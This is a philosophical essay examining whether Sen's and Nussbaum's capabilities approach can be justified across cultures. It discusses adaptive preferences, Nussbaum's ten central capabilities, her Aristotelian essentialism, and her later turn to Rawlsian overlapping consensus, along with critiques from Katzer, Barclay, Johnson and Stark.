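# The Capabilities Approach and Its Claim to Hold Across Cultures

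## What is the capabilities approach, and in what sense is it meant to be universal?

The capabilities approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going by what they are actually able to do and be. Older approaches look at how much money people have or how satisfied they feel. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford University, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses the idea to compare countries in its annual Human Development Reports.

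Nussbaum makes the bolder claim that every society owes each person ten particular capabilities, whatever that society's religion or traditions. Whether this claim can hold across cultures depends a good deal on what "universal" means, since the word covers several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as eating well enough or voting. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Capabilities are therefore a kind of freedom. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes them as "what real opportunities you have regarding the life you may lead".

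A person who is fasting and a person who is starving have the same nutritional functioning, but only the first has the capability to eat. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) uses Sen's example to explain why governments should aim at capabilities, making sure that people can eat and letting them decide whether to fast.

The opportunity has to be real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport, so she lacks the capability to vote. Someone may also be free to criticise the government but lack the capability because their society never gave them the schooling to do it.

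The usual objection to giving everyone the same resources is an example about a wheelchair. Suppose two people have equal incomes, but one of them cannot walk. She has to spend part of her income on a wheelchair, which leaves less for everything else, and even then she can go only where a wheelchair can go. Their capabilities are therefore unequal even though their resources are equal. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) makes the same point, that the person in the wheelchair needs more resources to reach a similar ability to get around.

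Writers on the approach use the term "conversion factors" for whatever affects how well a person can turn goods into functionings. Disability is the most visible example. Sen also describes a man who earns and eats more than his neighbour but is worse nourished because he has a parasitic disease and a fast metabolism. Comparing only their incomes, or even how much they eat, would wrongly suggest that he is the better nourished.

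Sen's original version of the disability example mentions only "the ability to move about", not a wheelchair. He uses it to test three rival ideas of equality. Suppose that a disabled man gets half as much utility (pleasure, or the fulfilment of desires) as another person does from any given income. In an invented illustration, there are 100 units of income to divide, and utility rises with the square root of income. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total utility, gives the disabled man 20 units and the other person 80, because the other person gets more utility from the same income. Someone who wants both to have equal utility gives the disabled man 80 and the other person 20. The political philosopher John Rawls judged people's position by their "primary goods", meaning all-purpose goods such as income, rights and opportunities. On that measure each gets 50, and the disability makes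 no difference.

Sen points out that even equal utility, which seems the humane answer, may give the man nothing extra. He may be cheerful by nature, expect little from life, or believe that heaven will reward him, so that his total utility is as high as anyone's. He still cannot get about. If he has a claim to help, neither his goods nor his state of mind explains it, and Sen argues that the claim comes from his lack of a basic capability.

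Sen makes plain that his argument rests on an intuition, since he is testing principles against a case. Someone who thinks that a contented man has no further claim can reject the argument. Most people probably disagree, and Sen's later work on contentment gives a reason why they are right.

### Adaptive preferences

An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit unjust or deprived circumstances. In the 1985 lectures, Sen imagines a poor, overworked and ill person who has learned to be satisfied through religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Wanting what one will never get is painful, so people with little hope cope by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Measures of satisfaction then show the smallest shortfall in some of the places where deprivation is worst.

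That is why both authors distrust satisfaction as a measure. Nussbaum argues that if women have adjusted to second-class status, a government that asks them only what they want and how satisfied they are will find good reason to leave things as they are.

*Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier people in India tend to report more illness than poorer people, although life expectancy and death rates suggest that wealthier people are healthier. Poorer people who have always had a bad chest may no longer count it as an illness. But wealthier people also see more doctors and so receive more diagnoses, which would produce the same pattern without any adaptation. The finding is therefore decent evidence that self-reports can mislead, but weaker evidence that adaptation is the reason.

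People's own judgement still matters to Sen. He counts happiness as one valuable thing among others. He also separates desiring from valuing, because a person can value something, fail to get it, and learn to be happy without it. He wants to know what people would value on "serious and fearless reflection".

An outside observer, though, may be unable to tell a preference shrunk by deprivation from one the person has thought through. Sen lists religion among the sources of contentment in both lectures, and a devout person might well answer that she came to accept her lot by reflecting on it. So anyone who calls a preference adaptive has to show both that the circumstances are unjust or deprived and that they produced the preference. The second is much harder to show, especially when the observer comes from another culture.

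### The ten central capabilities and the threshold

Sen uses capabilities mainly to compare how well people live. For example, he compared life expectancy in China (67 years) with life expectancy in India (55 years). He leaves it to public reasoning to select and weigh capabilities. Nussbaum offers a partial theory of justice, with a fixed (though revisable) list of central capabilities and a threshold for each. A society that falls below any of these thresholds fails in basic justice.

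Shortened, the list in *Creating Capabilities* runs:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from violent assault (sexual and domestic violence included), opportunities for sexual satisfaction, and choice in reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with an adequate education and with freedom of expression and worship.
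5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without a development blighted by fear.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and planning one's own life.
7. Affiliation: living with and toward others, and having the social bases of self-respect and equal standing.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
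10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Each of these is something a person should be able to do but has no duty to do. The entitlement belongs to individuals, so a family's prosperity does not make up for a wife or daughter falling below the threshold. A government also cannot trade one item for another, so it wrongs people by denying them religious freedom even if it feeds them well. And since people differ in what they can do with the same resources, those who need more help to reach the threshold should get more.

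When a poor country seems unable to deliver all ten capabilities at once, Nussbaum says the right response is to look for a way to remove the need to choose between them. She calls such choices tragic because every option wrongs someone. Poor parents in India, for example, may keep a child out of school because the family cannot live without the child's wages. She cites the state of Kerala, which offered flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than replaced the lost wages. India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools.

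How high the threshold should be is less settled. Nussbaum lets each nation set it, within limits, in keeping with its history. For some items, such as political liberties, a minimum is not enough and people must be equal, because giving women half a vote would be an insult wherever the minimum was set. She leaves open whether the threshold should be the same in every country. A lower threshold for poor countries would seem to disrespect people who happen to be born there, but a single threshold would require rich countries to share the cost and might be too prescriptive.

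### Four senses of "universal"

Nussbaum believes that she can justify her list "all round the world". Four different claims could stand behind a phrase like that.

In one sense, a claim is universal if it applies to everyone, which is a matter of scope. Nussbaum's claim very nearly does. It covers every child of human parents who is capable of some kind of active striving, however severe the disability, and leaves out only people in a permanent vegetative state and those born without major parts of the brain.

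Whether the basic capabilities are the same everywhere is a separate question. One could hold that every human being is entitled to a set of basic capabilities and still let the set differ from country to country. Sen partly took this view in 1979, when he said that the idea was very general but that any application of it "must be rather culture-dependent", especially in how capabilities are weighted. The answer also depends on how generally we describe a capability. Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist, about being able to appear in public without shame. Two societies can share this capability even if it requires quite different clothes and shoes in each.

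Universality can also concern justification, that is, whether there are reasons one can offer to everyone, including people who do not yet agree. This is different from acceptance, which is whether people do agree, or would.

Sen (1999) argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that a value can be universal even if some people reject it, though critics often assume otherwise. If a universal value needed everyone's consent, he says, there might be none, since someone has objected even to motherhood. He counts a value as universal if people anywhere "may have reason to see it as valuable". Gandhi, for example, called non-violence a universal value while knowing that not everyone practised it. Nussbaum likewise argues that justification depends on the quality of the argument, not the number of supporters, so a moral demand can be justified long before most people accept it. She adds that a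 justified list of capabilities is a basis for persuasion but does not by itself license sanctions or force against a country that rejects it.

Acceptance still matters to both Sen and Nussbaum. Sen points out that democracy gained adherents as it spread, and Nussbaum hopes that people of different faiths can each endorse the list from within their own view of life. But the claim that people "would" agree is ambiguous. It could mean that they would agree after sound reasoning, which makes acceptance nearly the same as justification. It could also be a prediction that they would agree if someone explained the list to them today, and surveys can provide evidence about that.

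Bodily integrity is universal in scope, but its content is the same everywhere only at a general level. Nussbaum claims safety from domestic violence for every woman in every country. The item also includes choice in reproduction, yet by her own account the approach does not specify the details of a right to abortion.

The capabilities approach is not universal in the sense that everyone already accepts its values. In UNDP's 2023 Gender Social Norms Index, which covers 85% of the world's population according to Common Dreams, 25% of people thought it justified for a man to beat his wife (Dawn, 2023). People adapting to their own deprivation cannot fully explain this figure, because it includes men. People also disagree within cultures. In Pakistan, 45.4% of less-educated women justify wife-beating, compared with 16.2% of women with at least twelve years of schooling, according to Gallup Pakistan's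 *Pakistan has the highest rate of justifying wife beating* (2026). The gap may show what women conclude once they have had the chance to reflect, but schooling may also teach people which answer an interviewer expects.

Nussbaum's argument links safety and consent inside the home to a woman's health and to her full equality as a citizen and worker. The appeal to health can persuade almost anyone, but the appeal to equality will not persuade a man who denies that women are his equals. So it is still fair to ask whether these reasons can be addressed to everyone, and the survey figures don't settle this.

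A view can also be widely accepted without being justified. Nussbaum observes that for many centuries people did not see that a wife's right to refuse her husband sex was a crucial part of bodily integrity. Nearly everyone agreed that she had no such right, and they were wrong. In 2003 Nussbaum wrote that about half of US states still did not treat forced intercourse within marriage as genuine rape.

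## Can a list of capabilities be drawn from a shared human nature?

Agreement cannot justify a list of capabilities if nearly everyone can agree on something false. In papers she wrote between 1987 and 1995, Nussbaum first justified the list by what human beings have in common. She took her method from Aristotle, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, who built his ethics around the virtues (settled dispositions to act well).

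Aristotle's ethics was an odd place to look for universal values at the time. Several philosophers who had returned to the virtues, including Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams, connected them with relativism, the view that moral standards hold only within a particular culture. Societies admire different traits, and Aristotle's own list includes a "great-souled" man who resembles a Greek gentleman. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) replies that relativists look at the names on Aristotle's list and miss how he drew it up.

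### Spheres of experience

Aristotle starts from a sphere of experience, a part of life in which more or less every human being has to make choices. Everyone faces death, has bodily appetites and lives among other people who want the same scarce goods. The "thin" definition of the virtue for each sphere is whatever it is to choose and respond well in it. A "thick" definition specifies what choosing well involves. Cultures differ over the thick definition, but they are giving rival accounts of the same virtue, so they really do disagree with each other.

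In Aristotle's example of thunder, people heard a noise in the clouds and named it before anyone knew what it was. Someone who thinks Zeus makes the noise and someone who offers a scientific explanation are arguing about the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong.

Nobody can opt out of a sphere. Even in a society with no word for courage, people face death and respond to it well or badly. Aristotle remarks that many of the virtues and vices he describes have no name in Greek, and Nussbaum takes this as a sign that he wasn't just recording what Greeks admired.

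Some of her examples set one society against another, and others set a society against its own past:

| Sphere | Aristotle's name for the virtue | Rival answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of death and other serious harm | Courage | Waving swords around; a more inward and civic attitude to death |
| Slights and injuries | Mildness of temper | The ready anger of Greek ideals of manhood; limited and controlled anger |
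| One's own worth | Greatness of soul | Greek pride; Christian humility |

Aristotle and a Christian may disagree about how people should regard their own worth. Aristotle's great-souled man thinks he deserves great things, and he does. A Christian may think that a proper view of oneself begins with one's weakness and sinfulness, so that humility means considering oneself small. Nussbaum argues that these ideals seem unrelated partly because the name "greatness of soul" already favours the Greek answer. If we ask instead what attitude people should have to their own worth, pride and humility are two answers to the same question.

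She adds that this debate actually happened. The Stoics, a later Greek school, came to use the word for a person who prizes virtue and thinks everything external, including the body, is worthless. Early Christian writers then connected it with their own view that earthly life has no worth.

The history is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the Christian writers inherited the word from the Greeks and could be expected to join the same debate. Two cultures that had never been in contact would make a better test. Still, it is hard to imagine a society whose members have no attitude to their own worth.

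### The "thick vague" conception of the good

Nussbaum needed a further step to get from virtues, which a person should have, to central capabilities, which a society owes a person. She found it in Aristotle's political writings. In *Nature, Function, and Capability*, Nussbaum (1988) reads him as holding that a lawgiver's task is to make people able to live well, which requires a fairly full account of what living well involves. Wealth cannot replace that account, because it is only a tool and too much of it can make a life worse. Aristotle criticises the legislator Phaleas for proposing to divide property equally without asking how property helps people to live well.

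Rawls deliberately used what he called a "thin theory" of the good, which goes no further than his primary goods and leaves each person to decide what a good life is. Nussbaum considers this too thin for a government to know what would benefit people. In *Aristotelian Social Democracy*, Nussbaum (1990) proposes a "thick vague conception of the good". It is thick because it identifies the ends of human life in all its main spheres, and vague because it describes those ends in general terms and leaves societies to fill in the details. For example, friends in England and ancient Athens have different customs about visiting, but in both places they enjoy each other's company and wish each other well.

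*Non-Relative Virtues* sketches an account of shared human nature based on eight features of human life: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, cognitive capability, practical reason, early infancy, affiliation, and humour. Several of these reappear in the later list of ten capabilities.

The early 1990s version also had two thresholds, as Gasper (2003) explains in *Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach in Perspective*. A life below the lower threshold does not count as human, while a life between the two is human but not a good human life. Someone who is always hungry and never rests, for example, is living a human life, though a bad one. A government that aimed only at the lower threshold would therefore be setting itself a very low goal.

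### Human nature seen from the inside

Nussbaum defended this view most openly in *Human Functioning and Social Justice* (1992), subtitled "In Defense of Aristotelian Essentialism". Essentialism here means that some properties are essential to a human life in any culture. The word was already a term of abuse in much of the humanities. Ball points out in *Martha Nussbaum, Essentialism, and Human Sexuality* that the title used "universalism" instead when the essay was republished in 1993.

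Nussbaum's essentialism is unusual in basing the list on how people understand themselves rather than on biology or a metaphysical theory. According to Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, she proposes in the 1992 essay to look at self-understandings from many times and places, especially myths and stories that give human beings a place in the universe. Aristotle reasoned similarly when he said that only humans have ideas of justice and injustice. Animals cannot form such concepts, and gods never face the limits that give justice a purpose.

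Nussbaum also asks readers to consider what changes a person could undergo and still be human, and what must be present before we would recognise a life as human.

This is an internal essentialism, because the evidence comes from within human experience. Kallhoff (2017), in *Realistischer Humanismus*, quotes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who credits Nussbaum with showing that Aristotle's conception of human nature is "internal and evaluative" rather than scientific in the modern sense. So calling something part of human nature already involves judging that it matters in a human life.

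The two questions do not always identify what Nussbaum wants on the list. Michael Green, who taught the 1992 essay, observes in Pomona College's *Aristotelian Essentialism Notes for October 28* that many people involuntarily lack sexual desire and nobody doubts that they are human. He suspects that sexual desire is on the list because societies often prevent people from acting on it. That may be a good reason to protect it, but it has little to do with what makes a life human.

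### Does a shared question have one best answer?

People who share a question need not share an answer, an objection Nussbaum raises herself. She recognizes that thunder is a poor analogy for courage. Everyone who hears thunder has heard what a theory of thunder must explain, but people who know the fear of death share only the circumstances that call for courage, and they may not even be looking for a single account of it.

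In reply, she concedes that debate may leave several acceptable accounts of a virtue, although she expects the number to be small. She also concedes that a general account may take different forms in different places, and that the right choice may depend on local detail, just as a navigator's depends on the weather. But debate can still rule out some answers, because people can see that a law is unjust without knowing exactly what justice is. One example is a law Aristotle mentions from the Greek city of Cyme, which automatically convicted a man of murder if his accuser could produce enough witnesses from the accuser's own family.

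That reply seems reasonable, and it suits a list of minimum entitlements, which has to specify what no society may deny people and can leave the rest open. But it means that the shared sphere settles much less than the word "non-relative" suggests. People have to rule out answers through debate, using standards they bring to it.

Nussbaum takes more seriously the objection that the spheres themselves may not be shared. The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that the Greeks treated sexual desire much as they treated hunger and thirst, as a drive to be mastered, and attached no great moral importance to whether a man's partner was male or female. If culture shapes experience this deeply, Greeks and modern Europeans may not have had the same experience to disagree about. Nussbaum accepts most of this argument. She agrees that nobody sees the world with an "innocent eye", and calls it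 naive to treat modern arguments about homosexuality as the continuation of a Greek one.

Nussbaum argues that human experience overlaps across cultures. Modern readers find much in Sophocles' *Antigone* strange but are still moved by it. Ball describes another example from a 1994 article by Nussbaum. The Greeks did not usually classify people by the sex of their partners, yet two speakers in Plato's *Symposium* casually mention people with a lasting preference for their own sex. Part of the experience was recognisably the same as it is today, even though the categories differed.

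Overlap between cultures is easiest to show for the body. Any baby might have grown up in any culture, and Nussbaum quotes the finding that there are no known ethnic differences in how people metabolise nutrients. This reintroduces some biology into the argument, though she offers it as a starting point for debate, not as a proof. The evidence also supports some capabilities on the list more than others. The case for a universal need for food is about as strong as a case in ethics can be, but there is no comparable evidence about voting.

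Property is even more doubtful. Aristotle complained that abolishing private property would leave people no chance to be generous. Marxists could answer that a better society would not need that kind of generosity. Nussbaum admits that one can imagine human lives without private property, and leaves open whether the virtues that depend on it belong on the list. Yet the ability to hold property is part of her tenth central capability. If it belongs there, it needs a different argument, perhaps that women without property are at the mercy of those who have it.

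### From human nature to what people are owed

Even if the list describes what is central to human life, it does not follow that anyone owes these things to anyone else. Cruelty and aggression are also part of human nature, as Green notes, and nobody thinks governments should help people develop them. He adds that one cannot dismiss these traits as unethical at this stage, because the argument is supposed to establish what is ethical.

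Nussbaum can avoid part of this difficulty because her account of human nature is already evaluative, so she doesn't claim to derive values from facts alone. Cruelty, for example, is common, but on reflection few people would say that a life without it was missing something. But someone who evaluates human life differently has made no mistake about the facts, so Nussbaum has to persuade that person in some other way.

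Katzer asks whether the method can produce the liberal principles on the list. By these he means non-discrimination, democracy, and individual liberties such as freedom of religion. He grants that people everywhere can make reasoned choices and need other people. But he argues that neither reflecting on what makes a life human nor studying how people understand themselves leads from these facts to liberal principles.

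Reflection on what makes a life human sets too low a standard for a list of capabilities. A slave in ancient Rome had no political control but was clearly a human being, and people survive under dictatorships. If the test is whether we can recognise a life as human, these lives pass, so the test gives no reason to demand a vote or a free press.

People's self-understanding does set a higher bar, but it supports several different ideals. For most of recorded history people lived in unequal societies, and many of the stories they told justify inequality. The Roman historian Livy tells how Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious commoners by comparing society to a body in which every part has its own job. At the other extreme, Friedrich Nietzsche admired an exceptional individual who has mastery over lesser people. On this view, a good life takes more than equality, and not everyone can have one.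 Katzer argues that getting liberal principles from such stories requires choosing the right ones, and that this choice rests on something other than the stories.

Katzer thinks that human dignity is the deciding factor in Nussbaum's later work. She asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and the modern idea of dignity already includes the equal status of all human beings. Liberal principles follow fairly easily from that, but equality is then a premise of her argument and is not derived from her account of the human good. Katzer does not think the premise is wrong, and he finds the approach most convincing for needs such as food, housing and health care.

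An Aristotelian has a good answer to some of this. Aristotle said that people seek the good and not the way of their ancestors, and he criticised traditions, including Greek ones. He never proposed to add up what people have said about themselves. An Aristotelian can criticise Menenius Agrippa's story in the same way. According to the story, the arrangement serves the commoners too, and one can check whether it does. A slave is able to plan a life, but an owner makes the plans. Someone who thinks that practical reason is central to human life can say, without any premise about equality, that this is bad for the slave, whatever stories the slave has heard. The same argument counts against forced marriage.

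The argument from human nature does not establish full equality, however. A woman with half a vote can still plan most of her life. An Aristotelian could reply that the half vote humiliates her and that humiliation is bad for a social animal, but this reply works best where she already regards herself as an equal. It also gives a Nietzschean no reason to care about her humiliation. Aristotle himself reasoned from the human good and defended slavery. Katzer therefore seems right about equality, even if he underrates how much of the list an Aristotelian can defend without appealing to equality.

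### A problem for believers

Drawing the list from human nature also raised a political difficulty. In 1987 Nussbaum wrote that ruling out views of human worth based on original sin would be "moral work of enormous significance". Original sin is a central doctrine for many Christians, and a state that justified its constitution in this way would be telling them that their faith was mistaken, even if they were happy with every item on the list.

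Mortality raises a similar problem. Nussbaum treats it as essential to being human, and says that an immortal being's values would differ so much from ours that it could not share our search for the good. But someone who expects eternal life may think that the human good is the good of a being who will live forever.

Leaving people free not to use their capabilities does not answer the objection, which concerns the reasons the state gives for the list. Nussbaum later wrote in *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism* that religious and secular people could not agree on political principles if the argument "presupposed one particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is Rawls's term for a religious, moral or philosophical view about life as a whole, and her Aristotelian account of human nature looked very much like one. By 1994, according to Ball, she had begun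 to present the list as something people could support from within different views of the good. Gasper reports that she came to regard the early papers as superseded.

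## Can people of different religions and philosophies agree on the list?

Nussbaum responded to this difficulty by seeking agreement only about politics and no longer about human nature. She took the idea from Rawls, whose *Political Liberalism* (1993) dealt with the same problem inside a single democracy.

### Rawls's overlapping consensus

When people are free to think for themselves, they develop incompatible views about God, morality and the meaning of life. Rawls doesn't expect this to end, because honest and intelligent people can weigh the same hard questions differently. A state that built its constitution on one of these views would show less respect to citizens who hold the others.

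Rawls therefore wants political principles to be freestanding, meaning that people can state and justify them without relying on any one comprehensive doctrine. A freestanding principle still has moral content. Religious liberty, for example, is a moral idea, but a citizen can accept it without settling whether God exists. Nussbaum (2014), in *Una revisión de “Liberalismo político” de Rawls*, the Spanish translation of a 2011 article, explains this with Rawls's image of a "module" that citizens can fit into different doctrines.

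An overlapping consensus exists when people endorse the same political principles, each from their own comprehensive doctrine. A Protestant might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because belief is none of the state's business. Stark (2009), in *Respecting Human Dignity*, explains that Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a mere balance of power. Two churches that tolerate each other only because neither can win have a modus vivendi, and it may end as soon as one grows stronger. In an overlapping consensus, the stronger church would keep supporting tolerance.

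Rawls used the consensus to show that a just society could be stable. He used a separate argument, based on a social contract, to determine what justice requires. He held that just principles are those people would choose if they did not know their own class or natural abilities. Nussbaum rejected the contract but kept the consensus, and many objections to her theory arise from that choice.

### From one democracy to the whole world

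Rawls drew his starting ideas from the public culture of democratic societies. Nussbaum believes that people in every country could reach an overlapping consensus on her list, even though they share no such culture. *Liberalizm Marthy C. Nussbaum* (Sławiński, 2017) cites Katzer's description of Rawls as relying on a common past and Nussbaum as hoping for a common future.

Nussbaum's precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Its drafters came from different nations and religions and agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on a theory behind them. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain saw this as a practical agreement that left deep differences in place. Nussbaum calls him the founder of political liberalism, the view that basic political principles should be justifiable without declaring one comprehensive doctrine true.

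The Declaration shows that drafters can reach such an agreement. It is weaker evidence that whole populations can, and Katzer adds that official support for liberal principles often does little to change how people live.

### How Nussbaum justifies the list

Since *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum's argument has started from an intuition about human dignity. Her list consists of the capabilities that a life worthy of that dignity requires. This standard is more demanding than her earlier test, which was whether we would recognise a life as human. We would recognise a Roman slave's life as human, even though it lacks what dignity requires.

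Nussbaum's idea of human dignity covers more than the ability to reason. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2004) describes Sesha Kittay, a woman in her late twenties with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. Sesha will never walk, talk or read, but she sways to music and hugs her parents. Nussbaum thinks of human beings as needy social animals, and on that view Sesha has as much dignity as anyone else.

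Nussbaum then tests the list using what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. She compares theories of justice with our most secure judgments and revises whichever seems weaker until they fit together. One such judgment is that a woman who has learned to accept second-class status still suffers an injustice, and most people would sooner give up a theory based on satisfied preferences than that judgment. Nussbaum made this comparison for preference-based utilitarianism in the 2000 book and for social contract theory in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), as she recounts in *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*.

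People's desires play only a supporting role in justifying the list. Stark notes that Nussbaum discussed the list with academics and lay people from various cultures and treats their informed desires as support for it. To screen out adaptive preferences, Nussbaum draws on women's groups that affirm equal dignity and reject hierarchy. This precaution is sensible, but people who already reject hierarchy will probably like an egalitarian list, so their support is weak evidence. The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar has also criticised this step.

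Nussbaum expects a consensus on the list to develop but does not claim that one already exists. In The Nation's interview *Martha Nussbaum Thinks the So-Called Retreat of Liberalism Is an Academic Fad*, she describes political principles that holders of the major religious and secular doctrines can "over time, come to accept". She hopes, for example, that Catholics and Jews can treat the list as one part of their own ethics. Disagreement today does not refute her prediction, but a prediction without a date is hard to refute at all, so it can't do much to justify the list now.

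### Is dignity precise enough?

The justification for the list therefore comes mostly from dignity. The philosophers Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell doubt that the idea of a dignified human life can pick out ten capabilities. They imagine a warrior who never laughs and likes to settle disputes by fighting. Both traits are recognisably human, yet the list includes play but not fighting, and the warrior must pay taxes to support a capability he considers worthless.

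Nussbaum can answer, as she does about cruelty, that fighting fails an ethical evaluation, but she still has to explain how that evaluation works, since it now determines which capabilities are selected. Claassen and Düwell think that deciding which human abilities deserve moral protection is separate from deciding which of those a state should guarantee. For example, laughter may be good for people without being something that governments owe them.

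They suggest starting from agency instead, as the American philosopher Alan Gewirth did. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that all action requires, and must therefore claim a right to them. Because this claim rests only on being an agent, that person must grant every other agent the same right. If the argument works, even the warrior contradicts himself by rejecting it.

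The argument moves from needing something to having a right to it, and that step is doubtful. A person can want others not to interfere with her without thinking that they would wrong her by interfering. Agency also doesn't explain well what society owes to Sesha Kittay. The idea of dignity is vaguer, but it clearly applies to her.

### What makes a citizen "reasonable"

Rawls and Nussbaum expect only reasonable citizens to join the consensus. Nussbaum finds two tests of reasonableness in Rawls that are hard to reconcile. Under the ethical test, citizens are reasonable if they respect others as equals and accept fair terms of cooperation. The theoretical test concerns how coherent someone's doctrine is, how it deals with conflicts of values, and whether it belongs to a tradition that develops in response to arguments.

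Nussbaum wants to drop the theoretical test. According to Sławiński, she thinks it would exclude New Age beliefs, belief in UFOs, and even Christianity and Judaism, whose followers Rawls particularly wanted to persuade. She defines a reasonable citizen as one who respects other citizens as equals, and a reasonable doctrine as one that such citizens hold. Someone who expects aliens to land can therefore be reasonable if he respects others as equals, but a defender of aristocracy is unreasonable, however learned. *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* (2014) credits her with exposing an important ambiguity in political liberalism on this point.

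This is generous to religion, but it creates a dilemma. If reasonable citizens are by definition people who accept equal dignity, it is no surprise that they agree on principles based on it. If the consensus is among actual people, whatever they believe, then the list depends on their opinions, and people have often held unjust ones.

Suppose a religious community believes God values men and women equally and will judge them by the same standard. It also believes God has given them different roles, so that only men may vote, hold office or own land. Nussbaum's tenth capability includes taking part in politics and holding property on equal terms with others.

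A man in this community may sincerely say that women have the same worth as he does. If that is enough to make him reasonable, then reasonable people disagree about the tenth capability, and there is no consensus on the whole list. Nussbaum can reply that respecting women as fellow citizens means giving them equal civil standing. That seems right, but it puts much of the list's most disputed content into the definition of "reasonable", so there is a consensus only because the man's disagreement no longer counts.

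If Nussbaum counts the disagreement of a man who believes women should not vote, women's right to vote depends on how many people share his beliefs. Women who grew up in his community may share them too, and she would have to show that their opinion was an adaptive preference before setting it aside. A few centuries ago, a worldwide search for agreement would surely have removed equal political rights from the list.

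Over time, members of the community could come to think that equality before God requires equality before the law, and they would then accept the list for their own religious reasons. Johnson (2014), in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities?*, warns that reinterpreting critics' traditions to fit the list is dangerously paternalistic. The warning applies well to outsiders, but much less to women of the community who make the argument themselves, though they may not persuade the other members.

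The conflict is also narrower than it looks because the list concerns what people are owed as citizens. Members of a church that ordains only men can still support women's right to vote and hold public office. Nussbaum thinks human dignity entitles everyone to the ten capabilities, including people outside the consensus.

Nussbaum should admit that her idea of a reasonable citizen already includes equality, so a consensus among reasonable citizens is not independent evidence that people are equal. The consensus could still show that people who accept equality can accept the list without changing their beliefs about God or the soul. A believer in original sin could not accept her Aristotelian argument without changing such beliefs. But people who respect others as equals may still reject parts of the list, because they may doubt that governments owe anyone play or contact with nature.

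### Barclay's charge and Nussbaum's reply

In *What kind of liberal is Martha Nussbaum?* (2003), the philosopher Linda Barclay argues that the theory is really a comprehensive liberalism, meaning that it rests on a liberal view of how people should live. In Sławiński's summary, Barclay thinks the theory's central value is individual choice. Nussbaum says that capabilities are valuable in themselves, while Rawls treated his primary goods only as means to whatever people want. Barclay is also unimpressed by Nussbaum's hope for consensus, since everyone who proposes a political theory hopes that others will come to support it.

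Nussbaum replies that she is defending less than Barclay supposes. She separates three ideas within the ideal of moral autonomy:

- Morality does not need God.
- Each person is the final judge of his or her own conduct.
- People should be able to reflect critically on their own lives.

Nussbaum says religious people can't accept the claims about God and the final judge, but they can accept critical reflection, which is the only one of these ideas that her list includes in practical reason. Someone may use this capability to let a religious authority direct her life. Nussbaum contrasts her view with that of Joseph Raz, a liberal philosopher who thought the state should promote autonomy. She thinks a state that did so would insult many believers and soldiers, who do not regard an autonomous life as the only valuable kind.

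Nussbaum also answers the comparison with Rawls. She argues that his later work tied primary goods to a conception of the person taken from Kant, which brings them close to capabilities. If Rawls could borrow from Kant without adopting Kant's whole philosophy, she argues, she can borrow from Aristotle and Marx in the same way.

This is a good answer to the charge that Nussbaum is promoting autonomy as a way of life, but it does not show that every respectful citizen can accept the list. Some parents may regard critical reflection on their faith as a temptation. They can respect their neighbours as equals and still object to the state guaranteeing this capability, because the state would have to teach critical reflection to their children.

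Johnson thinks such cases leave Nussbaum with two options. She can shorten the list until all reasonable people could accept it, or she can keep the full list and apply it only to people who could accept all of it. He recommends giving up political liberalism instead. A government would then defend the capabilities because they are valuable and morality requires them, while showing restraint and cultural sensitivity in putting them into practice.

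A comprehensive defence of the list would be more candid, but a government that tells some citizens their view of life is mistaken treats them differently from one that asks only for equal respect. Nussbaum has reason not to defend the whole list this way when only parts of it seem to need it.

### Can the list be justified to everyone?

Stark argues that Nussbaum lost an important way of justifying political principles when she gave up the social contract. In Stark's view, people who can act for reasons are owed reasons for the rules that a state forces on them. Rawls offers such reasons by showing which principles people would choose in a fair situation. Nussbaum instead presents a list that fits certain intuitions and says that people could reach an overlapping consensus on it. Stark replies that the possibility of consensus cannot provide the justification that the contract does.

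Stark's reason is that Rawls's consensus covers both the principles and the argument for them. People must have an argument before they can agree on it, so their agreement can't be the argument. Stark has textual support from Nussbaum, who writes in *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism* that people can affirm "the political principles and the argument for them".

Stark also doubts that the consensus treats people like Sesha any better than a contract does. Nussbaum rejected the contract largely because only rational agents can make one. But only people who can reason can be "reasonable" in Rawls's sense, so the consensus leaves out the same people. Those who accept the list on their behalf act as trustees, and Nussbaum has said that trusteeship makes disabled people's interests depend on others' concern.

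Nussbaum has a fair reply to this second objection. It matters who takes part in a contract because the contract determines what people are owed, but a consensus that only makes the list stable does not do this. Sesha's entitlements come from her dignity, whether or not others agree. Still, this reply concedes Stark's main point, because if the consensus only provides stability, the reasons Nussbaum can offer people are her arguments from dignity and from our considered judgments.

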